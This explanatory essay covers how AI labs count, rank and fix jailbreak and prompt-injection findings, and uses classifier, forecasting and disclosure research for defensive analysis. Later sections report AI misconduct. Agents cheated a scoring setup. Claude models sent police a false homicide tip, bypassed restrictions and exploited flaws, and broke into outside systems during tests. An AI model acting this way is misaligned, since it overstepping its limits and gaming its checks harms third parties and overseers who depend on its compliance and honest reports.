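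Even the success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or sessions. The 62,000 successes were 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they divide by sessions, in which a participant could try several times. Their rate was 5.7% for direct requests and 27.1% for instructions hidden in data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a later competition focused on hidden instructions, in which 464 people made 271,588 different attempts against 13 newer models. An attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Participants managed this 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One person's 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

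Grouping attacks by wording finds only some of the overlap, since differently worded attacks may rely on the same weakness. The five widest groups held just 117 attacks. The researchers also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, but these overlap, and each attempt used about four. Software teams have a simpler test, which treats two reports as duplicates if one code change fixes both. A lab could likewise treat findings as one flaw if a single fix blocks them all, although it could be certain only after building the fix.

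For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The researchers removed only exact copies, so any rewording counted as a new success, and the total could keep growing even if participants were finding the same flaws repeatedly. The total therefore reflects participants' effort at least as much as the number of weaknesses in the models.

### Classifiers

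A lab can often block an attack without changing the model. One way is to add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and stops the ones that look harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a pair, one for requests and one for answers, trained on artificial examples that followed a written set of rules. The pair added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

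Anthropic's researchers then found attacks that got past this design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three replacements. In the final system, a check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together.

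Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack each system with questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
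| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

One flaw is too few to show that the final system is the safest. At the older design's rate, red-teamers would average 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts and find one or none about one time in nine. The three newer systems together are better evidence of improvement, with eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. However, the paid testers weren't the strongest possible attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

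The saving in computing is large enough to change what a lab can run on all its traffic. The refusals are an ongoing drawback, since a rate of 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000 requests, or 50,000 a day for a service that handles 100 million requests daily. Most of the people refused have presumably done nothing wrong.

A quick fix to an AI model can make it refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers soon reported a way around its safeguards that made it identify software flaws. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users got the model back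 on 1 July, so the fix took less than three weeks, in which Anthropic and the government also reviewed the report.

A precise classifier takes longer to build than a broad one. Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier so broad that it sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining, which cut these diversions by about 85%. A broad classifier is a bit like Ghost's temporary blocking rule, quick to apply but imprecise.

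### Blocking a new jailbreak from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a lab can learn from a single successful attack. They gave each defence one example from each of six known families of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per family as extra training data. The best defence, a retrained classifier for incoming requests, cut the success rate of attacks from the same families more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose.

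Much of the protection came from training on the variations. Across both sets of test attacks, about 12% succeeded when the classifier had trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% when it had also trained on the variations. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts at 12% give a 72% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts at 1.3% give a 73% chance. The extra training therefore meant that an attacker needed about ten times as many attempts, whereas a correct software patch normally stops the attack altogether.

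The researchers also chose the test attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to get around the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues think responding quickly works best when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious harm, because the lab then has time to notice. They warn that it may be inadequate if a single answer could do serious harm. The Fable 5 repair fits their results, but Anthropic's 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported.

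### Retraining, limits on access and accounts

Retraining the model comes closer to fixing the cause, because the model then declines the request on its own. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Google considers jailbreaks a long-term problem that takes several disciplines to solve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both views may be right, since blocking known attacks with a classifier is much quicker than training a model to resist new ones.

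Newer models resist old attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This overstates the newer model's resistance, because nobody had designed the attacks for it. Zou and colleagues found that the same attacks tend to work on models from the same developer, so a weakness can persist from one version to the next.

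Limits on an agent's tools work even if the model is fooled. An agent that reads strangers' emails can't be tricked into sending money if it has no way to send any. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because attacks that beat the most resistant model worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Such limits also reduce what the agent can do for its user.

A lab can also limit who has access to a model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. It says it is blocking tasks such as penetration testing on Fable 5 until it can better restrict them to people it knows are legitimate.

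These limits are also software and can have flaws. A tool in Amazon's Strands Agents software prompted a person for consent before running code, but an attacker could bypass this step, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5, which every deployer then had to install.

Labs that host their own models can also search past conversations for misuse and act against the accounts involved. This has little effect on other users, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who knows it, and the people who misused the model may open new accounts.

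### Who has to install the fix

A software flaw can last longer after its patch comes out than before, as happened with Ghost, because some users don't install the patch. A hosted model largely avoids this problem because the lab runs it and can change it for everyone at once. Fable 5's new classifier automatically reached even people who would never have installed an update. A lab can also withdraw a model from all its users, which Ghost's maintainers could not do with their program.

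When a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep running an old copy and switch off any classifier that came with it. The person who fails to update ordinary software is usually the victim, but with jailbreaks of an open-weight model it may well be the attacker, who wants to keep the old version. Prompt injections are more like ordinary software flaws in this respect, because a company that runs an open-weight agent has good reason to replace it with a safer one.

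Open-weight models also reduce the value of fixing a flaw in another model. Anthropic found that several other models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 is from a family of open-weight models, so an attacker could have switched to it if the jailbreak had been fixed.

### No CVE and no list of exploited jailbreaks

Jailbreaks generally don't get a CVE. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks and false statements by its models. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers. Without a CVE, a jailbreak can't appear in EPSS or KEV.

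Products built around a model can still get CVEs, as Amazon's did. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, a Luxembourg centre that handles security incidents, lists 32 vulnerabilities under the type of mistake that covers prompt injection. That is a small number compared with the roughly 100,000 CVEs published in 2026.

Evidence of real attacks is also harder to share. Sensors at many companies can detect an attack on Ghost, but normally only the lab and the user can see a conversation with a hosted model. The victim of a prompt injection may see nothing wrong in the agent's reply. Each lab must therefore estimate the probability of misuse mainly from its own records. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that labs share reports with competitors.

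### Severity scales for jailbreaks

CVSS is a poor fit for attacks on models. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* used CVSS version 3.1 to assess risks to AI systems in healthcare and found that it can't directly express some of them, such as attacks that run up the operator's computing bill. Approximating these with the standard options gave quite different attacks similar scores.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A rater scores four things:

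- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The total determines the level, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is always CJS-0. Unlike a CVSS base score, the rating can therefore go out of date as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but it would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

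Adding the four scores treats rankings as if they were quantities, which is what CERT/CC objected to in CVSS. Raters may raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix exists, but not lower it. If they often raise it, the top levels will fill up and no longer single out the worst findings.

Labs also have a reason to rate jailbreaks too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that labs grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages a lab's reputation. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs, so they know the process well but aren't neutral. Anthropic judged Amazon's finding to be minor, although the government had restricted the model because of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, around the same launch, Anthropic also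 rejected another tester's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. A working exploit usually settles whether a software flaw is real, but with a jailbreak, people may agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it matters.

### Proposals for shared reporting

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from seven, on one of OpenAI's forms, to 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, details that developers say they need. A tester whose attack works on five companies' models may have to fill in several different forms.

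FLARE-AI is a free tool that produces one report for many recipients. Following a 2025 paper led by Longpre, it accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker. Its form has questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to send as evidence. Only six answers are required. The tester can then send the report to AI developers, CERT/CC and incident databases. The designers consulted 49 experts, some of whom tried early versions on real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the tool gets flaws fixed sooner.

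Easier reporting could overload the people who receive the reports. If one click sends a finding to 20 developers, 20 teams have to check it. A standard form should make each check quicker, but the number of reports may still grow faster, as it did at curl.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would check jailbreaks once for all labs. It would grade them by a common standard, alert every affected lab and publish how long fixes take. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading labs with a proper route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require testers to keep their findings secret. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

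*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that tag each report so that developers can subscribe to reports about their own models. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity. A shared centre would suit jailbreaks particularly well because attacks transfer easily between models, but criminals would want to steal its collection of working attacks.

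### Arrival and capacity at an AI lab

A lab can group findings that one fix would close, then count arrivals as new groups and capacity as the number of groups it can fix in a month. Little's law still applies, and priorities still fail to protect urgent work from delay once that work fills the team's capacity.

The simple formula for waiting time doesn't apply to flaws found by red-teaming, because it assumes that the team fixes one flaw at a time, while a single classifier update can address many. If a lab starts an update every two weeks and each takes two weeks to build, a finding waits an average of one week for the next update to begin and two more for it to finish, whether ten findings arrive or a thousand. If each update also blocks a few more harmless requests, the lab may reach the most refusals it will tolerate before it runs out of engineering time.

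Checking is more likely to be overloaded for AI models than for software, partly because attacks on models don't work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it once will wrongly dismiss it half the time, and one who tries it three times will do so one time in eight. At ten minutes each, checking the 62,000 successful attacks from the 2025 competition would take over 10,000 hours. The organisers used AI judges and had people review only appeals.

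Fixes for AI models may also need more follow-up work than Linux kernel fixes, because attackers can easily vary a blocked attack. A lab that counts only its first fix for each finding would underestimate its workload.

Among the results from software, the hope that AI will eventually exhaust the supply of old flaws applies least well to AI models, because a new model can keep its predecessor's weaknesses and add its own. But retiring a hosted model removes its whole backlog of flaws at once, which few software maintainers can do. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it has tested, though they now take far more effort to find.

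## How should an AI lab rank its red-team findings?

Since EPSS and KEV don't cover jailbreaks, an AI lab would have to build its own score to estimate the chance that somebody will misuse each finding in the next month. Nobody seems to have published one, and the data it needs are hard to collect. Even an accurate score would rank some findings too low, because the rarest kinds of misuse can do the most harm.

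### What an EPSS for model flaws would need

EPSS is trained on a list of flaws that includes the ones attackers ignore. A lab could make a similar list from its red-team and bounty reports after grouping findings that the same fix would close.

The lab also needs records of which findings people went on to misuse, to serve as labels. A lab that hosts its own model can search its conversation logs for misuse, but somebody still has to recognise it.

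Fixing a finding also hides how much it would have been misused. If a lab blocks the findings it fears most within days, hardly anyone gets to misuse them, and they look harmless in the records. A score trained on those records would rate the most dangerous kinds of finding as safe. EPSS has less of this problem because sensors can record an exploit attempt even when the target is patched. A lab could similarly count the attempts it blocks.

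The score must use only facts recorded before the misuse, such as how many tasks a jailbreak works for, how much skill it takes and whether anyone has posted it online. If staff fill these in afterwards, the score will look more accurate than it is. KEV looked too good for this reason in Shimizu and Hashimoto's study, which used the list as it stood on the last day of the test period.

To test the score, the lab would freeze it on some date and count the misuse that followed. A single lab would probably have too few cases. If it logs 200 separate flaws in a year and people misuse 5% of them, it has ten cases. If the score caught four of them, its true coverage could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Labs could pool their records to get more cases, but they replace their models often, and attacks on last year's models may be a poor guide to attacks on this year's.

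### What labs record and what they publish

Labs already hold much of this material in their conversation logs, monitoring results, bounty reports and misuse investigations, but publish little of it. Anthropic issues a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

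In the same month, Anthropic published a threat report on the misuse of Claude for cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and weapons-related work (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Like KEV, a threat report covers misuse that has happened, but no shared identifier links a case of misuse to a jailbreak.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In a billion outputs, that could still mean almost 100,000 cases of getting around a restriction and almost 2,000 of clear dishonesty. Because these rates cover kinds of behaviour rather than individual findings, an outsider can't use them to check whether the lab gave high severity ratings to the findings that people misused.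 The lab could check this if it recorded which finding lay behind each case.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A lab without records of misuse can still measure how often its model complies with harmful requests. But a test set may have 1,000 queries while a popular model receives billions a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures.

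The first step is to sample many answers to the same query. The share that shows the unwanted behaviour is the query's elicitation probability. A jailbreak that fails on the first try might work once in 5,000 tries, so recording only pass or fail loses useful information about failed attacks.

Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

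ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the much larger number of queries they expect in deployment.

In practice this gives a simple rule. Write the highest probability as 10 to a negative power. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the size of that power shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most successful 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and the most successful 0.1% at least 10⁻³. The factor is then 3/4, and the forecast runs like this:

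| Queries | Power of ten | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | −1.27 | 5.4% |
| 10 million | −0.95 | 11% |

A lab may also want to know the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when each query gets one answer. The calculation is the same as for a break-in through any of several open flaws, except that each query has its own probability. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

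### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, an AI model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

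Across all sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the probabilities themselves were off by less than two percentage points on average. The forecasts erred on the cautious side. They were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

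A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key word. They used these data to forecast whether the best query would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

The forecasts can also help a lab decide how to spend its testing budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. They chose correctly 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% they would have got by always picking the option that was more often correct. When one option was more than 100 times as good as the other, they were right 79% of the time.

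Sampling takes a very large number of tries to measure the success rate of a query that succeeds only once in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more direct estimate that could feed into these forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test on 7,725 harmful requests, made up of 309 queries in 25 wordings each. The researchers used a random 30% to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and concluded that their estimates could model the risk of unseen queries. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put different wordings of the same query in both, which would make the forecast easier. The developers' tests of EPSS were also easier because the same flaws appeared in training and testing.

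Researchers have also tried to make models easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how to train an agent so that its results on a small set of tasks give a good forecast of its worst result on a large set.

### Why adaptive attackers break the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment will bring more queries of the same kind as those in the test. Their attacking model wrote each query without seeing how the target had answered the others. A real attacker reads a refusal, changes the next attempt, and may find in 200 tries a weakness that millions of independent queries would miss. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, but they leave this to later work.

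Attackers also share what works. In the table, the best of a million queries succeeds 5.4% of the time, and the forecast assumes that someone sends it once. If the attacker who wrote it posts it online and people send it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 99.6%.

The method is better suited to mistakes in ordinary use, because a patient who asks about a dose isn't trying to get a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues tested something similar with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, an attempt to gain power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does with real tools.

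The forecast is also incomplete for deliberate misuse. It estimates how often the model will comply with harmful requests over a given number of queries, but it can't predict how many people will try, which is closer to what EPSS measures, or how much harm a successful attempt would do.

### Expected harm

The table shows three invented findings. Harm is in arbitrary units, where 1 is the harm from one successful spam campaign.

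| Finding | Chance of misuse in a month | Harm if misused | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that writes spam | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prompt injection that steals from users | 5% | 60 | 3 |
| Jailbreak that helps to make a weapon | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |

Ranking by probability of misuse puts the spam jailbreak first and the weapon jailbreak last, while ranking by expected harm (probability times harm) reverses the order. A lab that trained a score on past misuse and followed it strictly would spend its time on the flaws people misuse most often, even if they do little harm.

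The numbers in the last row are guesses. Even a lab with 50 open findings like the weapon jailbreak should expect only one case of misuse every 17 years, too few to check the 0.01% against experience. The harm figure is just as hard to check, and adding a zero to it can move a finding to the top of the list.

How much an error in estimated harm matters depends on which findings are compared. The weapon jailbreak stays ahead of the spam jailbreak unless the lab has overestimated its expected harm more than 50-fold. It stays ahead of the prompt injection only if the lab has overestimated its expected harm less than 3.3-fold, and nobody can estimate harm that precisely. The average error for Jones and colleagues was about 50-fold, and they were forecasting only one part of the calculation.

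A lab can avoid most of this guesswork by putting a small class of catastrophic findings ahead of everything else, without estimating their probability. If the class is small, other fixes are delayed only slightly. In the earlier example of an overloaded team, fixing ten urgent flaws first each month, out of 150, lengthened the wait for ordinary flaws from six months to 6.7. The wait would grow by only about a ninth even if every finding in the top class turned out to be harmless. That delay seems reasonable for protection against irreversible harm.

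As in any priority queue, ranking findings works only while the top class stays small, so the lab needs a strict test for that class. For example, a jailbreak might qualify only if it gives detailed answers to real weapons questions and adds to what a person could find elsewhere. People will still disagree about borderline cases, as Anthropic and the US government did over the Fable 5 jailbreak.

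The lab should rank everything below that class by expected harm divided by the work the fix takes, which queueing theorists call the cμ rule. Suppose the spam jailbreak takes half a day to block and the prompt injection takes 20 days. Fixing the spam jailbreak first delays the other fix by half a day, which adds 0.05 units of expected harm. Fixing the prompt injection first leaves the spam jailbreak open for another 20 days, which adds 0.13. So the spam jailbreak should be fixed first, although the prompt injection's expected harm is 15 times higher.

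### Delaying a release

A lab can also limit how many findings arrive by holding back a new model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

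The pause differs from the one curl's maintainers took in July, when they stopped accepting reports but people kept running the program with all its flaws. Nobody outside the lab and its chosen partners can misuse a model the lab hasn't released to the public. The lab can also keep testing it, so the backlog may grow without increasing the danger to the public.

However, a pause doesn't stop findings about models that are already public. Suppose a lab receives 30 separate flaws a month and can fix 20, so after a year it has a backlog of 120. If two thirds of the new flaws come from newly released models, a pause cuts arrivals to ten a month and the backlog shrinks by ten a month. A two-month pause would clear only 20 of the 120. Clearing them all would take a year, or six months if the lab also moved enough staff to fix 30 a month.

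Anthropic seems to be both slowing development and putting more people on safety work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei writes that no incident prompted it. A commenter on the post, RogerDearnaley, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

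Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers can use that one, and the pause protects fewer people. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes laws that would slow the whole industry. Critics doubt his motives. Trent had argued in September that slowing the frontier would work as a "moat" that protects the leading companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on news of the pause.

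### Letting AI agents do the fixing

Labs can also automate part of the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks and prompt injection.

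Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. For each benchmark, a standard test of the failure, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. A method that improved two benchmarks but did nothing for a third got a mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easy part.

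For all ten failures, the best method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement was often partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible gain, so it would be much too early for a lab to mark sycophancy as fixed after such a run.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had one attempt of up to eight hours, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model use, plus the computing for training. A researcher at $150 an hour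 costs $1,200 for one eight-hour day.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported result. The main experiments checked that the models kept their skills in maths, general knowledge and following instructions, but only later runs on larger models checked whether they refused more harmless requests.

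In one of those runs, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the most relevant result for a lab, but it covers only ten failures, and nobody has tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

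If these results hold for models in public use, a lab could work on all well-understood failures at once without ranking them, as deployers do with automatic updates. Ranking would still matter for findings without a benchmark, including most new ones, because the agents have nothing to measure progress against. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test.

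They also propose something close to an EPSS for model flaws. A forecaster would study earlier generations of a model, including how developers trained them and how they failed, and predict which failures the next generation will have. A lab could then build tests for the most likely failures first. The labels would be easier to collect than records of misuse, because the lab can check whether the new model fails. But there have been only a few generations of each model to learn from, and predicting a failure doesn't show how much harm it would do.

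### Findings that nobody has noticed yet

Ranking helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and claimed that it might have information about a case. Its instructions forbade logging in, giving personal data or making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

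The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune reports that the police first learned of it from Anthropic on a Wednesday in October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Even if the team had started on a fix within eight hours, as in the earlier priority-queue example, the total delay would have been almost the same.

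The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's October report. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The police seem to have disagreed, pointing out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. A lab that rates severity only by its own standards will miss this kind of disagreement.

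One of the security incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), and disclosed them in July. The search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while preparing material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in from January.

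The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 75 years of full-time work, so a lab has to leave most of this checking to AI. Anything the first scan doesn't flag stays unread until someone has a reason to search again, and a score trained on past misuse would count it as a finding that caused no harm.

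All of these incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests or internal use, so a pause on public release would not have prevented them. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Until then, those tests can't show how its models behave on real websites.
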